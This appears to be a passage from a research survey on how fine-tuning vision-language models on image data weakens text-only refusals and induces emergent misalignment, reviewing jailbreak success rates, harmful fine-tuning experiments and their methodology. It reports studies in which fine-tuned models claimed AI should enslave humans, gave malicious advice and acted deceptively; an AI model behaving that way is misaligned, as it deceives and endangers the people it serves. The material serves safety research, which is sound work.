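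Tests of protective training have the opposite problem, because a model that almost never gives harmful answers has little room to improve. Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR on plain harmful requests was 2%, too low to show whether a white image made the model safer. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched to harder requests, some of them disguised with published attacks. The white image reduced ASR from 17% to 7% on the undisguised requests. It seemed to raise ASR from 63% to 73% on requests disguised as code, but that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

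A model with a low refusal rate may still be able to recognise the harm. On part of VLSBench, a safety instruction in the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%. Some of that gain could come from the model becoming more cautious about harmless requests too, but the benchmark has no harmless image-text pairs to test for this.

### A matched comparison

The factorial test by Li and colleagues shows how much a comparison of text and image scores can depend on the choice of requests. Gemma-4-31B refused 94.5% of the typed harmful requests but 89.1% of the harmful scenes paired with a neutral instruction, so it looks less safe with images. When the typed requests stayed the same and only the scenes were added, its refusal rate rose to 99.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell in both comparisons, by 28.6 points in one and 13.8 in the other. The choice of requests may also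 affect the results of a 2026 fine-tuning study by Gulati and Raval, in which multimodal tests showed more damage than text-only tests.

A matched control uses each harmful request in several versions, before and after fine-tuning:

- **No image:** the typed request alone.
- **Blank image:** the same words with a plain image. The difference from the text-only version is the effect of attaching an image.
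- **Relevant image:** the same words with a picture related to the request, in the same dimensions as the blank one. The difference from the blank version is the effect of what the picture shows.

If fine-tuning reduces refusals by about the same amount with no image, an irrelevant image or a relevant image, the damage does not depend on the image. If refusals fall with either image but not without one, training has changed how the model reacts to attachments. If they fall only with relevant images, that would suggest training has changed how the model uses the images' content. These comparisons assume that refusal rates before fine-tuning leave similar room for change in all three cases.

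It helps to test with an unrelated photograph as well as a blank image, because the two affect refusals differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 4.9% of harmless questions with a white square attached and 18.4% with an ordinary photograph.

In all these versions the harm is in the typed words, so they show whether images interfere with text refusals. Testing image-grounded safety requires keeping the question the same and changing the picture, as *ContraSafe-VL* does. Deleting the picture does not give a good text-only control. When Hu and colleagues did this on 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B's outright refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%, perhaps because it could not tell what the question referred to. Replacing the picture with a written caption preserves more of the meaning. This raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of safe answers from 16.0% to 22.5% but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0% to 11.5%.

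The comparison should also follow individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested each prompt with and without a white image in the same run, because Qwen3-VL-8B's text-only refusal rate varied between 51% and 54% from run to run even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. In one run, the model answered 30 borderline prompts without the image but refused them with it, and did the reverse for one. A fine-tuning study could track the same prompts through training in this way.

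## Benign image training and text-only refusals

Vision-language models usually refuse fewer harmful text-only requests than the language models they were adapted from, even when almost all of their image training data was harmless. The measured drop ranges from about one percentage point to more than 40. Whether the images cause this drop is much less certain, because visual instruction tuning also trains a model to answer many new questions.

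The earliest result is from 2023, when Qi and colleagues joined Llama-2-7b-Chat to CLIP, a vision encoder, and trained it for one pass over LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset that includes images. The share of responses to their 330 harmful instructions that received the top harmfulness score rose from 0% to 18.8%. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.05 to 1.95.

Qi and colleagues meant the run to imitate how developers were then building VLMs, so it started from a language model that had never processed an image. Most later evidence also comes from comparing a VLM with its language backbone. These comparisons can show a loss of text-only safety, but they cannot give a transfer ratio because the backbone has no attack success rate (ASR) on requests with images.

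### LLaVA and its backbone

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only prompts to VLMs and to the language models they were built from. Their main example was LLaVA-1.5, which is built from Vicuna. The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo. They counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance.

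The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered without such a phrase. "Cleaned" models are versions that Zong and colleagues retrained after removing harmful examples.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with a simple prompt attack | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
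| LLaVA-7B, cleaned | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, cleaned, LoRA | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, cleaned | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, cleaned, LoRA | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat (backbone) | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
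| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

LLaVA-7B complied with about twice as many plain AdvBench requests as Vicuna-7B, but that is only three more per hundred requests. The change was larger on XSTest, where Vicuna-7B answered 19 of the 200 unsafe questions and LLaVA-7B answered 53, a rise of 17.0 percentage points. The share of safe questions answered rose by almost the same amount, 17.2 points. Image training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, with the most effect on questions it had already been close to answering. Part of this was an improvement, since Vicuna-7B had refused about a quarter of the safe questions.

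MiniGPT-v2, whose backbone is Llama2-7B-Chat, lost more on the blatant requests. It answered 19.04% of AdvBench without refusing, and its backbone answered none.

When answers are checked only for refusal phrases, an evasive or muddled one counts as a success for the attacker, so Zong and colleagues also scored answers with a safety classifier, Llama Guard. Besides refusing less, LLaVA-7B had lost some general language ability. Its average on two language tests was 49.0, down from Vicuna-7B's 55.5.

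### Removing the harmful examples

Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, including sexual material, insults aimed at religious groups and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained both sizes of LLaVA. The cleaned models still refused less often than Vicuna, so the flagged examples did not cause the whole drop in refusals.

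Cleaning only partly restored the 7B model's refusals. With full fine-tuning, it undid only 4 of the 17 points by which compliance with unsafe XSTest questions had risen. With LoRA, it undid 9.5 of 21.5 points. The evidence from the 13B model is weaker. After cleaning and full fine-tuning, that model answered 6.5% of the unsafe questions, two questions more than Vicuna-13B (5.5%). A clear gap remained only under the prompt attack (63.5% against 49.8%).

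Cleaning also removed most of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few harmful examples. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, write that training more of a model's parameters damages its safety more, but LLaVA does not follow that pattern.

Zong and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier misses some harmful examples, so the retraining rules out only the ones it caught as a cause. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data before any training. They ran a newer Llama Guard over every question and answer and an explicit-image detector over every picture, and dropped any example that either flagged. They then applied LLaVA-1.5's training recipe to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The recipe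 first trains only the projector, then trains the projector and the backbone together on image instructions while the vision encoder stays frozen.

Text-only ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which contains many disguised requests. The overall rate, which WildJailbreak dominates, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. General language ability did not fall, as the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual skill stayed at 51.4%. Refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so this model too had become more willing to answer requests of all kinds.

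This is the best-controlled of the backbone comparisons, because Lee and colleagues trained the VLM themselves from the same checkpoint they compared it with. However, another table in the paper gives a text-only ASR of 58.6% for what should be the same model. The paper also reports a replication with Vicuna, but that model's scores match those of the publicly released LLaVA-1.5-7B in every column, so it may be the released model, which had no such filtering.

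Lee and colleagues also froze different parts of the backbone during training. Freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2 reduced the final text-only ASR from 58.6% to 41.3%. Freezing the layers below them gave 65.3%, and freezing those above gave 61.6%. The training data was the same each time, so the damage depended on which weights could change as well as on what the examples contained.

### Three pairs tested with an image attached

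Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, plainly and with each of four jailbreak prompts. They labelled all 1,800 answers themselves as refusals, neutral, harmful or unusable. On a sample of 100 answers, their agreement was 0.674, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

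All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. For LLaVA, the difference was 6 percentage points on plain questions and 27.5 with the jailbreak prompts. There were only 40 plain questions, so 6 points is two or three answers, and the jailbreak result is stronger evidence. The other two VLMs gave fewer harmful answers than LLaVA.

Hand labelling avoids the problem with refusal phrases, since a harmless evasion counts as neutral. However, the VLMs always received an image, either a photograph related to the question or a plain white picture standing in for text-only use. The white picture is a poor stand-in because attaching one can change how often a model refuses the same typed prompts, as Zhang and colleagues found. The choice of image also mattered in Pantazopoulos and colleagues' results, where the white picture led to more harmful answers than the related photograph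 with jailbreak prompts but fewer with plain questions. Some of the gap between LLaVA and Vicuna may therefore be a reaction to the attached image rather than a lasting loss of refusals on text.

### A study that found little loss

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 20,531 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, gore and pornography, and had a VLM caption each one so that every image was paired with text of roughly the same meaning. They asked three VLMs to describe the toxic content of each image or caption, and asked the VLMs' backbones to do the same for the captions. A language model judged whether each response was toxic, and those it judged non-toxic counted as successful defences.

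These are the rates of successful defence, in per cent, averaged over the seven categories with equal weight:

| VLM | Backbone, captions | VLM, captions | VLM, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

On captions, each VLM's defence rate stayed within about a point of its backbone's, but was lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and category. On images, the defence rate was close to zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that image training preserves text safety but does not extend it to images, and they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the hidden states of images and captions.

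The task limits what readers can conclude from these rates. A user who submits a photograph of a knife and asks for a description has not asked for help with anything harmful, so a model that describes the knife has not failed. Models do respond differently to captions and images of unpleasant content, but responding to such content is quite different from refusing to assist with a crime.

Tests of newer, unmodified VLMs on more demanding requests show a gap in the same direction, usually much smaller. *MSTS* (2025) pairs 400 prompts that need an image to make sense with text-only equivalents. MiniCPM-2.6 responded unsafely to 7.3% of the originals and 2.5% of the text versions, while GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% on both. MiniCPM-2.6 also gave more answers that were safe only by accident with images than without (9.0% against 2.3%), which suggests that it often failed to understand the request.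 In *SafeMT* (2025), every model except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer on text-only questions than on the versions with images.

### Why the studies disagree

Two pairs of models appear in more than one study, which helps to narrow down the reasons.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested Qwen-VL-Chat and its backbone. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found the VLM more harmful, while Xu and colleagues found the two almost equal on text. The choice of models cannot explain the different results, but the studies also used different tasks and scoring. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used prohibited questions and jailbreaks with an image attached, while Xu and colleagues asked the models to describe a caption.

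Zong and colleagues measured a rise of 3.2 points from Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench. Lee and colleagues compared the same two models on their own text-only benchmarks and measured a rise of 47.1 points, from 11.6% to 58.7%.

Much of this variation comes from the prompts. Zong and colleagues used the same scoring throughout, and the difference between Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-7B was 3.2 points on plain AdvBench requests, 8.9 with the prompt attack and 17.0 on unsafe XSTest questions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2, the difference was 19.7 points on SorryBench and 47.2 on WildJailbreak. A model can keep refusing the most obvious requests while losing many of its refusals of subtle or disguised ones, though the MiniGPT-v2 result shows that refusals of obvious requests can also decline.

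Scoring and set-up also affect the measured rates. On safe XSTest questions, both groups found that Vicuna-7B refused 26% or 27%, but Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 8.8% and Lee and colleagues found 25.3%. The two groups used different generation settings, and Lee and colleagues' paper describes its refusal scoring as a keyword search in one place and a GPT-4 judgement in another. Absolute rates are even less comparable. Lee and colleagues report a text-only attack success rate of 56.1% for MiniCPM-V-2.6, while *MSTS* reports 2.5% unsafe responses for the same model.

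Two features of the study by Xu and colleagues made a loss of refusals hard to detect. Two of their three backbones defended against only about a quarter to a third of the captions, so they had few refusals to lose. Vicuna-7B, the backbone used for InstructBLIP, refuses nearly all of AdvBench, but InstructBLIP's developers had kept its language model frozen during image training, as was common in early VLMs. Image training therefore could not change its answers to plain text, and the small differences in its scores must come from something else, such as prompt format or a different version of the backbone. Only the other two pairs of backbone and VLM can be used to test whether training the backbone on images weakens text refusals.

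The results are compatible if image training makes models more willing to comply with requests but hardly affects how they describe unpleasant text. Checking this would require testing Xu and colleagues' models on typed requests for harmful help, with no image attached.

### Images or any instruction tuning

Comparing a VLM with its backbone shows the combined effect of everything developers did between the two models. For LLaVA-1.5, that included training on ShareGPT, a collection of text conversations with chatbots. For MiniGPT-v2, it included training on Unnatural Instructions, another text dataset. Some of the harmful examples in LLaVA's data may well have come from the text portion, since multilingual and role-play jailbreak prompts don't require an image. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where it had one, so a VLM and its backbone may also have received different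 safety instructions.

Further text-only instruction tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Qi and colleagues (2023) provide the best available check on how much of the loss of refusals after image training this explains. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat separately on LLaVA-Instruct and two text datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for one pass each with the same batch size and learning rate.

| Training data | Images | Harmfulness rate before | After | Rise in points |
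|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | yes | 0% | 18.8% | 18.8 |
| Alpaca | no | 0.3% | 16.1% | 15.8 |
| Dolly | no | 0.6% | 12.1% | 11.5 |

The final rates for LLaVA-Instruct and Alpaca differ by about 9 of the 330 test instructions, which could easily be chance. Training on text alone caused a loss of roughly the same size, so the 18.8-point rise after image training is not evidence of an effect specific to images. The comparison can't rule out that images contributed, because the three datasets differ in their questions, answers and length, and Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt for each.

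None of the backbone comparisons above includes a control run without the pictures. Simply removing them would teach the model to confidently answer questions it cannot answer, such as "What colour is the car?", and this might itself affect refusals. Replacing each picture with a detailed caption would give the model a basis for its answers. If the caption-trained model then lost as many text refusals as the image-trained one, the loss would be a side effect of learning to answer questions, not of the images. A larger loss with images would point to something in the visual input, though long captions and pictures also differ in how much the model has to learn to use them.

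### Fine-tuning a finished VLM

Starting from a finished VLM avoids several of these problems, because the model already handles images and the researchers know exactly what training they added. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on OmniAlign-V, a dataset of 205,000 image-question-answer triples with open-ended questions and long, informative answers. In the relevant run, they trained only the language backbone and froze the vision encoder and projector.

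Before fine-tuning, the model failed to refuse 2 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests (0.38%). Afterwards, it failed to refuse 236 (45.38%). This 45-point increase is far larger than the 3-point difference between LLaVA-7B and Vicuna-7B on the same benchmark.

This result does not cleanly measure transfer from images to text, for several reasons. Wang and colleagues do not state whether these requests came with an image. They counted answers without refusal keywords, so some of the 236 may have been harmless. They reported this rate for only one of the models they trained on the dataset. They also had no matching text-only run, which matters because long, helpful answers could weaken refusals with or without images. The result does show that ordinary image data can remove nearly half of a VLM's refusals of blatantly harmful requests when training changes only the backbone.

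In a contrasting case, Lee and colleagues further trained their Vicuna-based VLM on WildVision-Chat, a set of about 46,000 conversations about images, and its text-only ASR barely changed, from 58.7% to 57.6%. This model had already lost much of its safety before the additional training, whereas Qwen2-VL started out refusing nearly all AdvBench requests. The datasets and tests also differ, so the two experiments cannot show whether a safer starting model is more fragile.

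For natively multimodal models such as Gemma 3 4B, only this second kind of experiment is possible, because they have no earlier text-only version with finished safety training to compare against. The before-and-after results so far all come from adapted models, the most recent of which, Qwen2-VL, dates from 2024. Wang and colleagues avoided its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, in case its training data already included their fine-tuning data. A natively multimodal model might lose fewer text refusals if its safety training included ordinary image questions that it was supposed to answer, because fine-tuning on similar questions would then change it little. It might also lose just as many, if training on long, compliant answers is what weakens refusals.

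## Harmful image training and text-only behaviour

Training a VLM on harmful answers about images can change how it answers text-only questions. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. Afterwards, a judge model rated many of its answers to general text questions unrelated to faces as harmful. The effect was large at high LoRA ranks and almost absent at the lowest rank.

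The experiment measured emergent misalignment, which is different from a loss of refusals. No published study appears to have trained a VLM on harmful image data and then tested whether it still refuses harmful text-only requests.

### Harmful views and harmful requests

Emergent misalignment first drew attention in text models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the models claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

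In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the same research, Evans describes models that express harmful views but still refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) measures compliance with harmful requests, while tests of emergent misalignment measure harmful answers to harmless questions.

All of Gulati and Raval's text-only test questions were of the second kind. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 150 prompts covering general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A high score on them shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but the model might still refuse every request for help with a crime.

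### The faces dataset

The training data contained about 1,800 image-text pairs. Two large models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6, generated leading questions about a person's character, habits or prospects, along with stereotyped answers. Gulati and Raval then matched the text to portraits from UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity.

The portraits are ordinary and the prejudice is in the typed questions and answers, so the experiment tests harmful text paired with harmless pictures. It cannot show what a model would learn from harmful images.

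Each run made one pass through 1,500 examples in batches of four, for 375 training steps. The LoRA matrices covered every linear layer in the vision encoder and the language backbone. Gulati and Raval varied the rank from 8 to 256 and kept the learning rate fixed. They tested the models on the 150 text prompts and on 250 questions about everyday photographs. The questions came from LLaVA's training data and the photographs from MS-COCO.

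Text-only requests use only the backbone, so training on image data clearly changed how the backbone handled plain text. It is unclear whether the pictures contributed, because Gulati and Raval did not repeat the training without them. They had a safe answer for each example but report no run trained only on safe answers. Such a run would have shown how much fine-tuning on this kind of data raises the scores even when the answers are safe.

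### Scores and transfer ratios

The judge, GLM-4.6V, scored answers from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. Each model answered every question three times. Gulati and Raval kept the worst score for each question and averaged these scores across questions.

| Model | Image questions | Text questions | Text ÷ image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.37 ± 0.33 | – | – |
| Rank 8 | 39.12 ± 1.51 | 1.19 ± 0.52 | 0.03 |
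| Rank 128 | 70.71 ± 1.22 | 41.19 ± 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Rank 256 | 71.38 ± 1.14 | – | – |

The last column is an approximate transfer ratio, calculated from severity scores instead of ASR. A proper ratio would compare increases from the baseline. Gulati and Raval do not report the text baseline, but they describe 1.19 as close to it. If the text baseline was between 0 and 1.19, the ratio is 0.58 to 0.59 at rank 128 and 0 to 0.03 at rank 8, so the baselines make little difference.

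Keeping only the worst of three answers has a larger effect. At rank 128, averaging the three scores instead lowers the image result from 70.71 to 55.23. Image scores remain higher than text scores at every rank under either method, but the text-to-image ratio may change. For example, if every answer is either fully harmful or harmless, and 60% of image answers and 20% of text answers are harmful, the ratio is 0.33. The chance that at least one of three independent answers is harmful is then 94% for images and 49% for text, a ratio of 0.52. The published ratio of 0.58 could therefore overstate how often harmful behaviour appeared on text compared with images.

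The text scores also seem to have varied more than the image scores. If the ± values are standard errors across questions, the standard deviation at rank 128 was about 31 points for text and 19 for images. The model may have given very harmful answers to some text questions and nearly normal answers to others.

### The repeated figure

In a second experiment, Gulati and Raval varied the share of harmful examples in the training data (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with the rest benign) and tested the models on the image questions. The score was 39.12 ± 1.51 with 10% harmful data and 70.71 ± 1.22 with 100%. If the mixtures also had 1,500 examples, about 150 harmful examples were enough to produce more than half the score of the full harmful set. Gulati and Raval do not report text-only scores for the mixtures, so this experiment does not show how transfer depends on the amount of harmful data.

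The paper reports the same result for 10% harmful data as for rank 8 with entirely harmful data. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places in both the average and the error, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake. A later version of the paper still contains both. The appendix gives a rescored value only for rank 128, and Gulati and Raval's abstract in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR includes neither figure. The paper has other small inconsistencies, such as referring to seven models trained at different ranks but listing six ranks.

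The transfer ratio at rank 8 is probably low despite this problem. The text score is 1.19, so even an image score of 10 would give a ratio of 0.12. The image score would have to be about 2 to match the ratio of 0.58 found at rank 128. If the mistake is in the other experiment, the claim that 10% harmful data causes severe damage loses its main evidence.

### What the effect of rank may mean

Gulati and Raval suggest that a model learns better at a higher rank, including when it learns harmful behaviour. For one large matrix in each block of Gemma 3 4B, rank 8 trains about 0.4% as many values as the full matrix holds, and rank 128 trains about 6.3%.

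Gulati and Raval's settings also made training stronger at higher ranks. LoRA normally multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the experimenter chooses. They set α equal to r, so the multiplier was always 1. In the earlier calculation, the effect of the first training step was proportional to Ax·Ax', which is a sum of r terms. The usual random starting values for A do not vary in size with r, so this sum grows on average in proportion to r. The first step at rank 128 therefore moves the output about 16 times as far as at rank 8. AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales the step for each trained value, but the change in output is still a sum of r contributions. The difference between ranks may shrink as training continues, because later steps depend on how much the model has already learned.

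Stronger training could explain the change in the ratio even if text and images share as much as before. A weak update may push only the image answers past the threshold for harm, while a stronger one may push the text answers past it too. The image score also barely rose between ranks 128 and 256, and Gulati and Raval note that it levelled off earlier than the text score. After that point, any further rise in the text score increases the ratio.

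Alternatively, the low-rank model may have learned to give hostile answers only when it received a picture, since every training example included one. This would resemble the earlier result in which a superficial cue in the training requests limited how far compliance spread. A higher rank might then have allowed training to change the model's behaviour more generally.

Training the rank-8 model harder would help distinguish these explanations. If its text score stayed near 1 while its image score rose to 70, the narrow rule would look more likely. If the text score rose to about 40, the original difference would mostly reflect the strength of training.

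It would also help to compare models with similar training losses, since Gulati and Raval's comparison of ranks does not control for loss. In text models, Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful training data fell. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, none gave much better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

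### Why the image scores might be higher

Gulati and Raval interpret the gap between image and text scores as a sign that VLMs use information from both modalities when they give misaligned answers. They also warn that text-only tests may underestimate the damage. The warning is reasonable, since a developer who tested only the rank-8 model's text answers would have missed most of the change. Their explanation for the gap is less certain, because the two sets of questions differed in more than whether they included an image.

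The image test was much closer to the training task than the text test was, because both asked the model a question about a photograph. The text prompts covered knowledge, reasoning and instructions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in text models, emergent misalignment varies more between tasks than between subject areas, and is usually greatest when the training and test tasks match. For instance, models trained on harmful tutoring gave more misaligned answers to tutoring prompts in many subjects than models trained on harmful critiques did. The gap Gulati and Raval found between image and text results might therefore be partly due to the similarity between their training task and their image test.

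Some of the photographs may also have been similar in content to the training data. MS-COCO contains many pictures of people, and a stereotyped remark about a stranger in a street scene is much like one about a portrait. Gulati and Raval's examples also include hostile answers about a picture of a zebra, so the damage extended beyond pictures of people. But they report one average for all 250 questions, so the separate scores for photographs with and without people are unknown.

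A third possible cause is the vision encoder. LoRA changed the encoder as well as the backbone, and only answers about images depend on the encoder. If training made the encoder worse at representing photographs, the model would describe them less accurately, and the judge would count some of those errors as misalignment. Training only the backbone would remove this possible cause.

Gulati and Raval could test the effect of the image more directly by keeping the question the same, as Li and colleagues did for refusals with text-only, blank-image and harmful-image conditions. To test emergent misalignment this way, they could add a blank or unrelated picture to each of the 150 text prompts and replace the pictures in the 250 image questions with detailed captions. If the added pictures raised the text prompts' scores towards 70, the model would have learned to behave worse whenever an image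 is present. If the image questions still scored about 70 with captions, the task would matter more than the modality.

### Can a judge's score measure the effect?

The judge's instructions make the gap harder to interpret. The judge had to consider whether the model had misrepresented an image or missed something dangerous in it, extra checks that did not apply to the text questions. The instructions also told the judge to choose the higher score range when uncertain and to give the model no benefit of the doubt.

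One published answer to an image question scored 95 out of 100, in the range reserved for catastrophic misalignment. Gulati and Raval describe it as a hallucination about skydiving, unrelated to the picture. An invented scene can be harmful as well as false, but it is primarily a failure to describe the image. If such failures were common, part of the image score would measure lost ability rather than misalignment.

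Most of the scoring guide also concerns requests a model should refuse. Its example for a score in the 40s is an answer giving partial help with weapon modifications. The test questions were about general knowledge and ordinary photographs, so the judge had to decide how a rude or inaccurate caption compared with dangerous instructions. An average of 41 does not mean that 41% of the answers were harmful, and it may not represent the same severity on text as on images.

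Researchers also disagree about what counts as emergent misalignment in text models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) define it as broad misalignment caused by training on narrowly harmful data. A critic in an online discussion of the work objected that the misalignment crossed topics but stayed within the fairly narrow task of giving open-ended advice, and took this as a sign that it does not cross domains easily. Another commenter replied that the dispute was mainly about definitions, including how varied the bad behaviour must be to count as broad.

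The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of 24 questions from the original research almost always showed more misalignment than larger sets of user questions and harmful prompts. In one example, harmlessness scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores from the model's activations before the harmful training. A difference between two sets of questions may therefore reflect how vulnerable those questions already were before the training.

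A single score can also conflate several kinds of change. A model trained on stereotypes may repeat them about new people, copy the aggressive tone of the training answers, lose the ability to answer sensibly, or become more malicious in general. Only the last clearly matches what most people mean by emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues, following Betley and colleagues, had judges score coherence separately from alignment, which helps identify confused answers. Gulati and Raval used a single score and report no check by human raters. They argue that repeated sampling and a detailed scoring guide make the judge reliable, but acknowledge that other methods could validate its scores.

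These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. The judge gave the original model only 1.37 on the image questions, so it did not rate most ordinary answers as misaligned. The rise in the text score from almost zero to 41 is good evidence that the model's answers became much worse. The ratio of 0.58 is far less certain, because it assumes that the judge measured the same thing equally well on both sets of questions.

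### Ten components

Gulati and Raval also looked inside the fine-tuned models. They recorded activations at the last token for 2,560 samples and used singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions accounting for most of the activations' total squared size. If σᵢ is the size associated with direction i, the share captured by the first k directions is

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

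where the denominator includes every direction. The first ten directions captured 60% to 70%. Gulati and Raval conclude that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that a few directions describe most of it.

The calculation uses the fine-tuned model's activations rather than their change from the original model, so it does not isolate harmful behaviour. Those activations also represent the topic, language and form of the answer. The published formula also does not subtract the average activation. If a shared average made up half of the activations' total squared size, the first direction alone could capture about half of that total, even in a model with no harmful training. To show that the subspace is related to misalignment, Gulati and Raval would need to compare it with the same calculation on the original model, or apply the method to the differences between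 the two models' activations.

They report even fewer dimensions in the vision encoder, where fewer than five directions captured most of the total. But the encoder processes only the image, so its activations cannot contain the model's answer. Without a comparison with the original encoder, the result may only reflect how the encoder represents images.

A few shared directions would still matter for transfer if they controlled harmful answers in both modalities. Zhang and colleagues offer a better way to look for them. They subtracted each prompt's activations before training from those after it, found the main directions of change on the training prompts, and measured how well those directions reproduced the changes on test prompts. Researchers could use the same method to compare a VLM's changes on image questions with its changes on text questions. A large overlap would suggest a common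 change, but they would still need to intervene on it to show that it caused the harmful answers.

### Partial repair, tested on images

Gulati and Raval tried two ways to reverse the damage in the rank-128 model. First, they trained it further on about 2,000 examples labelled safe from BeaverTails-V, a multimodal safety dataset. These examples came from a subject area unrelated to the faces data. The image score fell from 70.71 to 40.79, reversing about 43% of the increase from the original model's 1.37.

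The other method, steering, changes the model's activations as it answers but not its weights. For a chosen layer, Gulati and Raval calculated the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, then subtracted a multiple of it at every step of generation. Unlike the ten-component analysis, this calculation uses the change between models. Steering worked best at layer 20, where it lowered the image score to 50.36. The same strength at layer 25 left the score at 69.09, and they suspect that such strong steering had made the answers incoherent. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17.

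The benign training result is consistent with *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, which found that retraining text models to behave well worked across tasks that differed from the original harmful one. Gulati and Raval report only image scores after both treatments, so their result does not show whether repair also transfers between modalities. A useful next step would be to calculate a steering direction from image questions alone and apply it to text-only questions. If this reduced harmful text answers without making them incoherent, it would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores in the two modalities.

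### The missing test of refusal

Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA without its flagged examples, but this cannot isolate the effect of harmful image training on refusals, because some of those examples probably came from text conversations and the models also learned from a huge amount of benign data.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite effect in several VLMs trained on neutral questions about threat-related images, with no safety labels. The models' ASR fell on several safety benchmarks, and they also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The paper proposes that repeated exposure to threatening images makes a model more cautious. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that threatening images need not weaken safety when the answers are neutral. Gulati and Raval paired ordinary images with harmful answers, and the model became worse. The target answers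 may matter much more than what the images show.

Giving Gulati and Raval's models clearly harmful typed requests without an image, along with harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, could test refusal directly. The missing controls are a version trained on the same questions with safe answers and another trained with written descriptions instead of portraits. If the harmful training left text refusals intact but made answers to ordinary questions hostile, it would have changed the model's general behaviour without disabling refusal. If refusals fell equally after training with portraits and with written descriptions, the harmful answers would explain the loss, with no special role for the images.

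Such a test should also include other models, since Gulati and Raval present detailed results for only one small model and one harmful dataset. An adapted model could respond differently to the same training.

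## Text-only fine-tuning tested with images and speech

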